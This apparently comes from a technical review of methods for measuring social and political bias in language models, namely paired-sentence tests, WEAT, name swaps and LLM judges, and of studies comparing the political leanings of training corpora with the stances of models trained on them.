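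A score of 50% doesn't reliably mean that a model has no leaning, either. Yahia and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B before training, and it chose the stereotyped sentence in 46% of all CrowS-Pairs items and 21% of those about religion. This is probably because an untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so the per-byte rule favours sentences made of long tokens. By the end of pre-training, the religion score had risen to 43%, a large move towards stereotypes, although comparing it only with 50% would suggest a leaning against them.

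Scores for single categories are also noisy. The revised English version of CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs, but only 72 concern physical appearance. Across ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, scores on these 72 pairs varied by 19 percentage points, while the overall score varied by 4.

A model that prefers "lazy" for one group might prefer it for any group. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023) raise this more basic objection in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*. To test it, they made control versions of StereoSet items, for example by replacing women with men or one nationality with others, and tested RoBERTa, an older model that fills gaps in sentences. They also tested a Slovak model on their own set of sentences.

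The scores for the original and control groups were almost the same, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. On the gender items, RoBERTa chose the stereotyped word in 71% of the original sentences and 64% of the controls. Of the items that StereoSet would count as evidence of a stereotype, between 30% and 47% had a higher score for the control group than for the original. Word frequency accounts for part of this, because the model tended to prefer the stereotyped word more when it was more common in books relative to its alternative, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.41.

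Their proposed correction subtracts the preference for the control group:

$$f=\ln\frac{P(\text{lazy}\mid\text{women})}{P(\text{diligent}\mid\text{women})}-\ln\frac{P(\text{lazy}\mid\text{men})}{P(\text{diligent}\mid\text{men})}$$

If a model assigns "lazy" three times the probability of "diligent" for women and twice the probability for men, *f* is ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41. The subtraction also cancels the overall frequencies of the two words, which are the same for women and men. For a model that matches its corpus, *f* is therefore the association gap for women minus the association gap for men.

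The models did lean towards the stereotypes, since the average *f* was positive on every dataset, though not clearly so on the small Slovak one. But *f* and the original score pointed in the same direction on only 51% to 62% of items. StereoSet can therefore correctly show that a model has stereotypes but misidentify which ones. Even with the control, the result can change with details such as the tense of a verb.

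CrowS-Pairs already compares two groups, but it has a similar weakness. When Pikuliak and colleagues negated its gender stereotypes, turning "Women are weak" into "Women aren't weak", the average preference for the sentence about women hardly changed, going from 0.32 to 0.28. The uncertainty was large, and models of that generation were bad at negation, but the result still suggests that something other than the stereotype affected the scores.

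Researchers also dispute the quality of the sentences. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), the paper that introduced the test, reports that crowd workers judged 80% of a sample of its pairs valid, compared with 62% for StereoSet. Pikuliak and colleagues cite a stricter review that accepted only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs pairs. Other researchers have since revised the test, and the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls it a sound probe if users allow for artefacts in measures such as sentiment.

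CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet could disagree even if all their sentences were well written, because they cover different stereotypes. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) sorted 410 of the tests' gender items into categories and found that roles and behaviours made up 53.5% of those in CrowS-Pairs but only 22% of those in StereoSet.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, works on word vectors (also called embeddings) instead of sentences. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in 2017 and modelled it on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words or faces with pleasant and unpleasant terms. WEAT needs two lists of names, *A* and *B*, and two lists of descriptive words, *X* and *Y*. For example, *A* could contain names typical of White Americans, *B* names typical of Black Americans, *X* pleasant words and *Y* unpleasant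 ones.

Its measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each word *w*, the test computes how much closer the word is to the names in *A* than to those in *B*, and then compares pleasant words with unpleasant ones:

$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

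$$S=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

Suppose pleasant words have an average cosine of 0.30 with White names and 0.20 with Black names, so their average *s* is 0.10. Unpleasant words have averages of 0.15 and 0.25, so their average *s* is −0.10. The difference is 0.20, and a positive difference counts as anti-Black bias. Instead of the sum *S*, many researchers report an effect size, which is this difference divided by the standard deviation of *s* across all the words. Its value is between −2 and 2.

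The WEAT became popular for comparing corpora. A researcher trains vectors on the writing of one region or newspaper, runs the test on them, and treats the result as a measure of prejudice in the text. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) showed that this measure can be badly wrong.

The researchers collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas, mostly from 2010 to 2014, and removed retweets. Many areas had too little text to train good word vectors from scratch, so the researchers first trained word2vec on about a million tweets drawn equally from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each one. They repeated this five times and averaged the WEAT scores for each area.

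Areas with higher anti-Black scores also had higher average racial bias, both on the reaction-time test (a correlation of 0.23) and in what people said about their own feelings (also 0.23). These correlations remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for poverty, education, population and region. But areas with higher scores had less racial resentment in surveys of White residents (−0.19), less opposition to affirmative action (−0.23) and less residential segregation (−0.19), the reverse of what a measure of prejudice should show.

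The result was explained by how often people mentioned Black names. Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and words of similar frequency tend to have similar vectors. A rare name therefore ends up closer to negative words, even if nobody has written anything negative about people with that name. Black names are rarer on Twitter in areas where fewer Black people live, so those areas had high anti-Black scores.

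When van Loon and colleagues accounted for the share of Black names among all the names in the test, none of the five relationships remained significant. The coefficient for reaction-time bias fell from 0.23 to 0.06, and the coefficient for opposition to affirmative action shrank from −0.23 to −0.08. The coefficient for segregation moved less, from −0.19 to −0.12, so name frequency explains less of that relationship. The WEAT scores therefore added no reliable information about these outcomes beyond the share of Black names, though this doesn't show that the tweets were free of prejudice.

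The effect of rarity is an artefact when studying the tweets, but it could be a real leaning when studying a model, because a model that uses such vectors may associate a rare name with unpleasant words regardless of why they are close. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) also distinguishes estimating the bias of a corpus from measuring the bias of a model. It focuses on the corpus, where the frequency of individual words can distort the estimate.

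An alternative is to compare PMI values directly, without using vectors. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) compares the two approaches on English Wikipedia. With word2vec vectors, very common words appeared to have a medium to large male bias. With GloVe, another type of vector, words appeared less female the more common they were. With PMI, the average bias was slightly male at every level of frequency. However, PMI values for rare words varied widely, and PMI misses indirect associations, which vectors can capture.

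Another alternative is to train vectors that hide whether a word is common or rare. In *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) tried such vectors, along with others from a larger language model, on 500,000 articles from 47 American news outlets. They compared the WEAT results with psychological findings about the stereotypes of liberals and conservatives. The new vectors came closer to those findings than word2vec did, but didn't fully match them. The findings are an uncertain standard because they describe individual people, not what newspapers print.

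### Scoring every token in a vocabulary

Comparing a pair of sentences tests only two of the words a model might have chosen. Pikuliak and colleagues note that their correction doesn't solve this problem. Scoring every token in the vocabulary avoids it. Christian and colleagues did this for the reward models that favoured "Love" and "Freedom". They posed a question, treated each token in turn as the complete answer, and recorded the reward model's score.

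This produces a ranking of more than 100,000 tokens, which researchers can summarise with psychological dictionaries, lists of words that psychologists have sorted by theme. One dictionary separates words about agency (achievement and freedom) from words about communion (relationships and care). If communion words score 1.2 on average and agency words 0.7, the difference is 0.5. Reward models use different scales, so researchers need to divide this difference by the standard deviation of scores across the vocabulary. If that is 2, the model scores communion words higher by a quarter of a standard deviation.

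The same method works on a base model, where one prompt gives the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. But these also reflect how common each word is. Subtracting the log-probability that each token has after a neutral prompt removes much of this effect.

Tokenization, dictionaries and question wording also distort the results. A dictionary word that a model splits into several tokens drops out of the test, and two models with different vocabularies lose different words. Counting a fragment such as "Lib" as "Liberty" is a guess. Dictionaries also ignore context, so "free" counts the same whether it means at liberty or without charge. A question about the greatest thing ever favors abstract nouns, so a leaning should also appear with other questions before anyone treats it as a general value of the model.

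### Changing only the name

To measure interpersonal bias in a realistic task, researchers can write a prompt, such as a request to assess a job application, and change only the applicant's name. If *y* is the model's rating and there are *n* prompts, the average difference between two names is

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i(\text{name}_1)-y_i(\text{name}_2)\big]$$

The prompts in each pair differ only in the name, so the quality of the application cancels out. If a model rates the same 100 applications 7.4 on average under one name and 7.1 under another, *D* is 0.3, and the difference must come from the names or from random variation in the answers.

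A name can suggest age, class, religion or region as well as the sex or ethnicity a researcher means to test, and some names are much rarer than others. As the Twitter study shows, if the Black names in a test are also the rarer ones, a difference in ratings could reflect rarity, ethnicity or both. Researchers can help separate these causes by using many names for each group and matching them by frequency. When a single prompt contains a name from each group, the order of the names also matters.

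A related test measures a model's associations instead of its decisions. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) describes one in which a model pairs words such as "home", "career", "art" and "science" with either Julia or Ben. One possible score is the share of home words paired with Julia plus the share of career words paired with Ben, minus 1. If those shares are 80% and 70%, the score is 0.5. A model that pairs every word with Julia scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a simple preference for one name doesn't count as a stereotype.

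Indirect tests can reveal associations that contradict a model's answers to direct questions. It is less clear how to compare the scores with human ones, because tests for people usually measure reaction times. Abramski and colleagues instead ask both models and people for words associated with a cue, then build a network from each set of answers.

### Comparing open answers

People mostly use assistants for open-ended answers, which have no fixed options to count, so researchers can show two answers to a judge and ask which is better, or which is more favourable to one side. The share of comparisons that an answer style wins is its win rate. If ties count as half, a style that wins 60 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 30 has a win rate of 65%. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model, known as an LLM judge.

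The judge may share the leaning of the model it assesses. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, warn that evaluations of this kind may inherit the judge's biases. How much this matters depends on what the judge is asked. Suppose answers lie on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and the judge treats −0.3 as the centre. It can still correctly rank an answer at −0.3 as further left than one at 0, because its error affects both equally. But if it is asked which of the two is more balanced, it will wrongly choose the one at −0.3.

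Ceron and colleagues provide some evidence of such errors in practice, although their models classified single documents rather than comparing answers. They combined a Qwen and a Gemma model to label text as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and checked the labels against human labels for 2,923 American news articles. The models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. Of the articles they labelled neutral, people had labelled 65% neutral.

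A left-leaning judge would produce this pattern, since it would classify some left-leaning articles as neutral. The pattern doesn't prove that the judge leans left, because left-leaning articles in the sample may have expressed their politics less openly, and the human labels may contain errors. The gap was smaller on 145 web documents, where 89% of right-leaning and 81% of left-leaning texts were identified.

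Human judges also disagree, more on some subjects than on others. When two annotators marked whether documents supported each policy, their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 for environmental protection but 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. An LLM judge that differs from one person on public spending may therefore be no less reliable than a second person. Comparing the LLM judge with several people on each topic is more informative than reporting one overall accuracy figure. Presenting each pair in both orders shows whether position affects the verdict.

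### From test scores to open answers

Measurements of the vectors inside a model are useful only if they are related to the text the model writes. The preprint of van Loon and colleagues' study cites earlier work that found no meaningful correlation between bias in word vectors and bias in the applications that used them. Jeliński and colleagues got a more encouraging result for newer models by measuring change instead of absolute levels. They fine-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma on harmless and harmful data, and measured how far each model's vectors for sentences about each social group moved towards its vectors for positive or negative sentences.

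This movement correlated with changes in biased or toxic output in 15 of 18 settings, with a strength of up to 0.84. However, the training was designed to produce large changes, and the correlation almost vanished for Gemma in one setting with a lighter form of fine-tuning. Internal measures may therefore be better for detecting that fine-tuning has changed a model than for measuring how biased it is.

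Forced choices are closer to open answers, but they add their own distortions. In BBQ, a multiple-choice test, a typical question mentions a janitor and a scientist and asks who failed classes at school, though the text gives no way to know. The basic score is twice the share of stereotyped choices among answers that name a person, minus 1, so zero is supposed to mean no leaning. Yahia and colleagues found that small OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters. Because the stereotyped answer is equally likely to be A, B or C, a model that always chooses A scores about zero whatever associations it has learned. The same models did show stereotypes on paired sentences.

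Political questionnaires have a similar problem. Kamal and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Röttger and others in which models changed their answers when they had to choose one of the Political Compass Test's options, and changed them again when the wording was slightly different or they could answer freely. Abramski and colleagues report that word-association prompts like the one with Julia and Ben predicted biased behaviour more accurately than tests on a model's internal vectors did. But that doesn't show that a model's choice between "agree" and "disagree" predicts what it will write in an essay. A stance score describes how a model answers a questionnaire, so anyone applying it to the model's advice or essays needs to test those separately.

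## Political text in training data compared with models' political stances

If word and opinion frequencies give models their political leanings, the balance of opinion in a corpus should match the stances of the model trained on it. Checking this requires the training text, which most companies keep private. Researchers therefore study the few models with open corpora, or use a public corpus in place of a private one.

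Ceron and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They chose three open models whose corpora overlap as little as possible, so that one shared body of text couldn't explain a leaning found in all three. OLMo 3 7B was trained on Dolma 3 and then on Dolmino 3, a smaller, cleaner corpus. Falcon2-11B was trained on RefinedWeb, and Pythia-12B on the Pile. For OLMo 3, they also examined the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning and the answers compared in preference optimisation.

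### Sampling and sorting the documents

Sorting 100,000 documents took about a day on one large graphics processor, so the researchers worked from random samples. They drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the other datasets except the preference data. They processed all of the preference data, which has only about 255,000 documents. They left out code and mathematics subsets, then removed documents that weren't in English. The percentages below describe what remained, so the political share of a whole corpus would be lower.

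The Qwen and Gemma models described in the previous section then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their prompt included instructions to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), agreement with party positions, and what the text emphasised or omitted. It defined left and right by the American Democratic and Republican parties. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the left or right label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used.

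| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pre-training) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (mid-training) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (pre-training) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (pre-training) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning data | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

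On average, only about 5.4% of documents in the four larger corpora and 2.5% in the two post-training datasets take a political side. Post-training data is more one-sided mainly because it contains so little right-leaning text. The left-leaning share is about two fifths lower in the fine-tuning data than in Dolma 3, while the right-leaning share is about five sixths lower.

Left- and right-leaning documents share many topics, including the federal government, climate and China. Minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing are more typical of left-leaning documents, while taxation, Christianity and gun laws are more typical of right-leaning ones. In the fine-tuning data, the keywords for some of the main topics include "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect". Part of its political content may therefore be example answers to sensitive requests rather than opinion writing.

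### How reliable the left-right ratios are

The true ratios could be higher, because the classifier misses left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones (see the previous section). Correcting only for missed documents would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to about 1.9 using the error rates for web documents, or 2.3 using those for news articles.

It is harder to correct for neutral documents that the classifier labels as political. On news articles, 83% of its left-leaning labels and 80% of its right-leaning labels were correct, but about two fifths of the articles in that test were neutral, compared with more than nine tenths of a web corpus. If the classifier labelled 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning, these errors would make up about a quarter of all documents labelled left-leaning. The test on web documents included no neutral ones, so it didn't measure how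 often the classifier makes this mistake.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular American news outlets, using human labels of individual articles to determine each outlet's leaning. The left-leaning share of these documents was 85.9% in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma 3 and 79.9% in Dolmino 3. However, 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning, so a corpus with the same number of articles from every outlet would have a left-leaning share of 79%, almost the same as Dolmino 3's. The check supports a leftward imbalance in popular news but provides little evidence about blogs, forums or smaller outlets.

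### Stances on eight policies

Because a left-right label doesn't show what a document argues for, the researchers used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to mark whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. They tested it on 200 documents labelled by people. Its average precision (the share of its labels that were correct) was 78%, and its average recall (the share of relevant documents it found) was 84%. It was least precise on law and order, at 69%.

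For each policy, the corpus gets a stance score on the same scale as a model's:

$$S_{\text{corpus}}=\frac{\text{support}-\text{oppose}}{\text{support}+\text{oppose}}$$

Neutral documents drop out. In the Pile sample, 2,697 documents supported a liberal society, meaning civil rights, gender equality and protection of minorities, and 887 opposed it. The score is (2,697 − 887) / (2,697 + 887) = 0.51. The paper's counts for the Pile and RefinedWeb give these scores:

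| Policy | Pile: support / oppose | Pile score | RefinedWeb score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,061 / 313 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society | 2,697 / 887 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Expanded social welfare state | 971 / 447 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 792 / 559 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 459 / 533 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 1,140 / 1,568 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
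| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | 611 / 1,680 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts, less debt) | 378 / 1,046 | −0.47 | −0.41 |

The leaning varies widely by issue, which a single left-right ratio doesn't show. Documents in the Pile that support environmental protection outnumber those that oppose it by more than three to one, but documents on migration are almost evenly divided.

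All six datasets lean in the same direction on each of the eight policies. The fine-tuning data leans significantly more strongly than the pre-training corpora on five of them, including welfare, migration and the environment, and the preference data does so on three.

### Correlations between corpora and models

The models answered the 239-statement questionnaire described in the previous section. Ceron and colleagues then compared each model's eight stance scores with the eight scores for its training data.

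| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference optimisation | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, final assistant | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
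| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, but five of the seven rows are stages of one model family. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers. The correlation is already above 0.9 for the OLMo 3 base model, so they conclude that models come to match their data during pre-training.

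The choice of policies makes these correlations less impressive than they look. The left usually supports four of the eight policies, and the right usually supports the other four. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will tend to have positive scores on the left's four policies and negative scores on the right's four, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

An imaginary model that scored 0.5 on all four left-wing policies and −0.5 on all four right-wing ones would have a correlation of 0.90 with the Pile's scores in the table and 0.91 with RefinedWeb's. Yet its scores would reflect none of the differences between issues, such as the Pile's strong support for environmental protection and near-even split on migration. Falcon2's actual correlation with RefinedWeb is lower, at 0.88. These correlations are good evidence that corpora and models lean the same way, but weak evidence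 that models copy their corpora issue by issue.

Ceron and colleagues report that law and order has the weakest stance in both the data and the models, which is one sign of a closer match. But in their counts for the Pile and RefinedWeb, migration is closer to an even split than law and order is.

The frequency account would be more convincing if models trained on more left-leaning corpora were themselves further left. The open corpora are too similar to test this well. The average correlation between the stance scores of the four pre-training and mid-training corpora is 0.96, so a model that matches one will probably match them all. The small differences that exist don't support the account. The Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four, but Pythia, which was trained on it, has the weakest stances and is the only model that slightly favours restricting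 migration. Pythia's invalid answers could be hiding a stronger leaning, however.

Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations between the stances in training data and those of models as "associative rather than causal". They say these correlations don't show that changing the data would shift a model's behaviour in proportion.

### Supreme Court cases and public opinion

A model's political stances may match its training data only because both resemble the views of some part of the public. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared models' stances with both training data and public opinion on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. A survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. For example, 53.6% of respondents agreed with the court that states could not ban religious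 gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The figure was 77.4% among Republicans and 29% among Democrats.

The researchers asked eight models the same questions, collected 30 answers per case, and recorded how often each model sided with the court. To measure the corpora, they searched for documents containing the names of the parties and keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection". Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the average rating as the corpus's position on the case.

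The clearest results come from two versions of an earlier OLMo model, because only these were trained on exactly the corpus under study, the original Dolma. Their answers correlated with Dolma's scores at 0.57 and 0.63, so the scores account for about a third of the variation in one version's answers and two fifths in the other's. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with those of the public as a whole, Democrats or Republicans.

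These correlations are lower than those of Ceron and colleagues, but in some ways they are better evidence, because they rest on 32 data points instead of eight and the survey allows a comparison with human groups. If a general leaning towards the left explained the match with Dolma, the OLMo models should have matched Democrats about as well. Xu and colleagues tested this with the Williams test, which compares two correlations that share a variable (here, the model's answers). The models matched Dolma significantly more closely than they matched the human groups.

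The other models give a less consistent picture:

- Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of its corpus, and 0.48 with Democrats. The difference was not significant, so the test can't show which it resembles more.
- T0 correlated significantly only with the general public. It had no significant correlation with C4, the closest public version of its own corpus.
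- BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with its corpora. The researchers suggest that text in other languages may have influenced its answers.
- GPT-4o matched Dolma and two other public corpora better than it matched people, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed what text it learned from.

GPT-4o's political stances may match the public corpora because its private corpus resembles them, as all of them draw on the web. But if a model can match a corpus it may never have learned from, a match between OLMo and Dolma doesn't prove that Dolma caused OLMo's stances.

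Llama 3 70B was both the judge of the documents and one of the models tested. If its ratings of ambiguous documents were biased toward its own political stances, the corpora would appear closer to those stances, and to the stances of similar models, than they really are. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a human annotator's on 60 documents, compared with 0.76 between two people on 20 documents. This agreement limits how large the bias could be but doesn't rule it out.

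Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo and its post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found their highest correlation there. The difference may arise because the post-training data contained little text about the court cases Xu and colleagues used. Only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the fine-tuning data, and only 10 did in the preference data. A model can learn a general attitude from post-training data that doesn't mention a particular case.

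### Social and economic topics in C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines 15 political topics in C4, a filtered web corpus used to train older models such as T5 and PaLM. A model labelled each document from several political points of view. The study found that the corpus leaned clearly left on social topics such as gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, but was fairly balanced on economic ones.

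The economic result is hard to reconcile with that of Ceron and colleagues, who found almost three documents against free-market policies for every one in favour in both the Pile and RefinedWeb. The economic result here comes from a different corpus, C4, and the two studies define their economic topics differently. Both studies agree on social issues, but the leaning of web text on economics is uncertain until someone applies the same method to all three corpora.

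The study also reports evidence that the corpus's leaning can carry over to models. *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives correlations between the stances in C4 and those in two models' answers. The correlation is 0.56 for Llama-3.2-3B, which is significant, and 0.40 for Gemma-3-4B, which is not. The makers of these models haven't published their training corpora, so C4 is at best a stand-in for them.

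The same summary shows how much a label can depend on the reader. Four political personas scored one editorial about tax reform on a scale where −1 is left and 1 is right. Two gave it 0.6, one gave it 0.1 and one gave it −0.2. Their scores for its stance on raising taxes ranged from −0.8 to 0.5. Averaging several scores reduces the influence of each one, but all four personas came from a language model, so they may share its errors.

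### Counting documents, words and arguments

Pre-training averages the loss over tokens, so a long document has more influence than a short one. Ten left-leaning posts of 300 tokens each add up to 3,000 tokens, while one right-leaning essay may contain 6,000. This sample would favour the left ten to one by document count but the right two to one by token count.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, counted tokens in FineWeb, another large web corpus. They classified sources using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Strongly right-wing sources supplied 24.8% of tokens in the 2025 release, up from 19.3% in 2020, and strongly left-wing sources supplied 22.4%, up from 18.9%. The paper doesn't specify the total used for these percentages, but it is probably the text from rated outlets, not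 all of FineWeb.

By this measure the right is slightly ahead, whereas Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning documents in every corpus. Counting tokens instead of documents is only one possible reason for the difference. Rating a whole outlet also counts its recipes and sports reports as political text. The list of outlets matters too. Ceron and colleagues used 94 of the most visited American ones, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had ratings for several thousand, many of which are presumably much smaller. Nobody has counted both documents and tokens in the same corpus with the same labels, so it isn't clear how much of the left's lead in documents would remain if tokens were counted instead.

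The balance may also change as news outlets restrict access to their text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler, which collects web pages, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. A future corpus that respects these blocks could contain proportionally less neutral news and more partisan text, particularly from the right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the changes seen so far in FineWeb.

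Counting tokens doesn't measure what a text argues. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for words that appear in the same sentence more often in partisan text than in text from balanced websites. For "immigrant", these words included "Republicans", "border" and "detention" on left-wing sites, and "illegal", "border" and "Trump" on right-wing sites. Text from both sides therefore strengthens the association between "immigrant" and "border", even where the writers want opposite policies. Labeling each document by its stance avoids this problem, but gives a passing remark the same weight as a long, detailed argument.

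### Base models near the political centre

If pre-training creates political leanings, base models should already have them. Ceron and colleagues report that the OLMo 3 base model leans the same way as the assistant trained from it, though more weakly, and that its stance is statistically significant on six of the eight policies. Other studies place base models close to neutral. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with American voters and finds the base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 near the centre, and their instruction-tuned versions close to strong Democrats. It attributes the partisan leaning mainly to later training. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also finds base models near neutral and tuned ones further left, but its estimates for the base models are very uncertain because their answers were poor.

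A score near the centre can also mean that a model can't answer the test questions meaningfully. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, so its apparent politics would depend entirely on how the questions were worded. The base versions of Llama 3.1 70B, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 gave varied answers, split almost evenly between liberal and conservative positions. That split could accurately reflect a corpus containing both, or the models could be answering inconsistently.

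Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, present a stronger challenge by measuring a model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one in which a military aircraft crossed a border and was shot down, and compared the probabilities the model gave each country when asked which had acted more justifiably. They then swapped the countries' order and asked which had acted less justifiably, to separate a real preference from a habit of choosing one answer letter.

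Bladon and Bent tested base and post-trained versions of seven models. Qwen 2.5's base model had no significant preference for or against China, although they describe its corpus as mainly Chinese. After post-training, the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. This pattern is not what we would expect if Chinese text simply made a model favour China.

Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models as near neutral, but all six scored on the anti-China side, from almost even odds to about 2 to 1 against. This could reflect a mild leaning from pre-training that post-training strengthened or reversed. One of the six, Mistral's base model, gave almost no probability to either answer letter, so its score means little. Preferences between countries may also come from a different source than opinions on welfare or the environment. Bladon and Bent accept that base models could hold preferences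 that a choice between two letters doesn't reveal.

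## Word associations and name frequencies compared with how models judge people

Researchers can test the frequency account more closely with stereotypes than with political opinions. They can count how often a group and an adjective appear together in a model's training corpus, then check in individual sentences whether the model assigns a higher probability to the adjective associated with that group in the corpus.

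Yahia and colleagues ran the paired-sentence tests CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet on more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. For two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, they also compared the results with word associations in each model's training data.

### Association gaps and model preferences

For each pair of sentences, the researchers calculated an association gap, such as the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" minus the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent". The counts for Pythia came from about 21 billion tokens of the Pile, and those for OLMo 2 from a random sample of its web text.

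A plain correlation between these gaps and the model's preferences could mislead, because a model may favour common words or short sentences whatever group they describe. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of other variables first. They ranked all the pairs by association gap, by the model's preference for the stereotype, and by four control variables. These were the frequency of the words the two sentences share, the difference and the sum of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in sentence length. They then predicted each pair's rank for association and its rank for preference from the controls alone, and correlated the prediction errors:

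$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i e_i^{\text{gap}}\,e_i^{\text{pref}}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^{\text{gap}})^2\;\sum_i (e_i^{\text{pref}})^2}}$$

Suppose word frequency and length predict that the Italian pair ranks 900th by association gap and 1,000th by preference, where a higher number means more stereotyped. If it actually ranks 1,100th and 1,300th, the errors are +200 and +300. When the two errors for a pair usually have the same sign, ρ is positive, and the model tends to prefer stereotypes that are stronger in its corpus than word frequency and length would predict.

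There was no such correlation at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant for both models on both tests. By step 2,000, each model had processed about 4 billion tokens, which is 0.1% of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B and 1.4% for Pythia 1B. OLMo 2 could still barely predict text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it typically gave the correct word a probability of 0.14%, compared with 21% at the end of pre-training. In the finished base models, the correlation was positive for most types of stereotype, so it doesn't depend on a single category such as gender.

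A statistically significant correlation can still be very small. With 1,677 pairs, as in CrowS-Pairs, a correlation of only 0.05 would be significant but would account for just 0.25% of the variation. Yahia and colleagues plot their partial correlations but don't print the values. *The Birth of Bias* (2022), an older study, gives some idea of what size to expect. It found a correlation of 0.33 between the gender bias in a language model and the difference between words' PMI with male and female terms, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation. Word frequency alone can account for a similar share. Its correlations with StereoSet scores in the study by Pikuliak and colleagues correspond to between 8% and 17% of the variation.

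Association gaps of this kind are rough measurements, so the correlations probably understate the link between corpus and model, though nobody has measured by how much. PMI is unreliable for pairs of words that rarely appear together, and it counts "Italians are not lazy" the same way as "Italians are lazy".

### How early the stereotypes appear

In OLMo 2 1B, the share of CrowS-Pairs items on which the model preferred the stereotype rose from 46.1% before training to 58.1% after 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pre-training. The share was 59.7% at the end of pre-training, so almost nine tenths of the total rise came in those first 130,000 steps. Nearly two thirds came in the first 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of pre-training.

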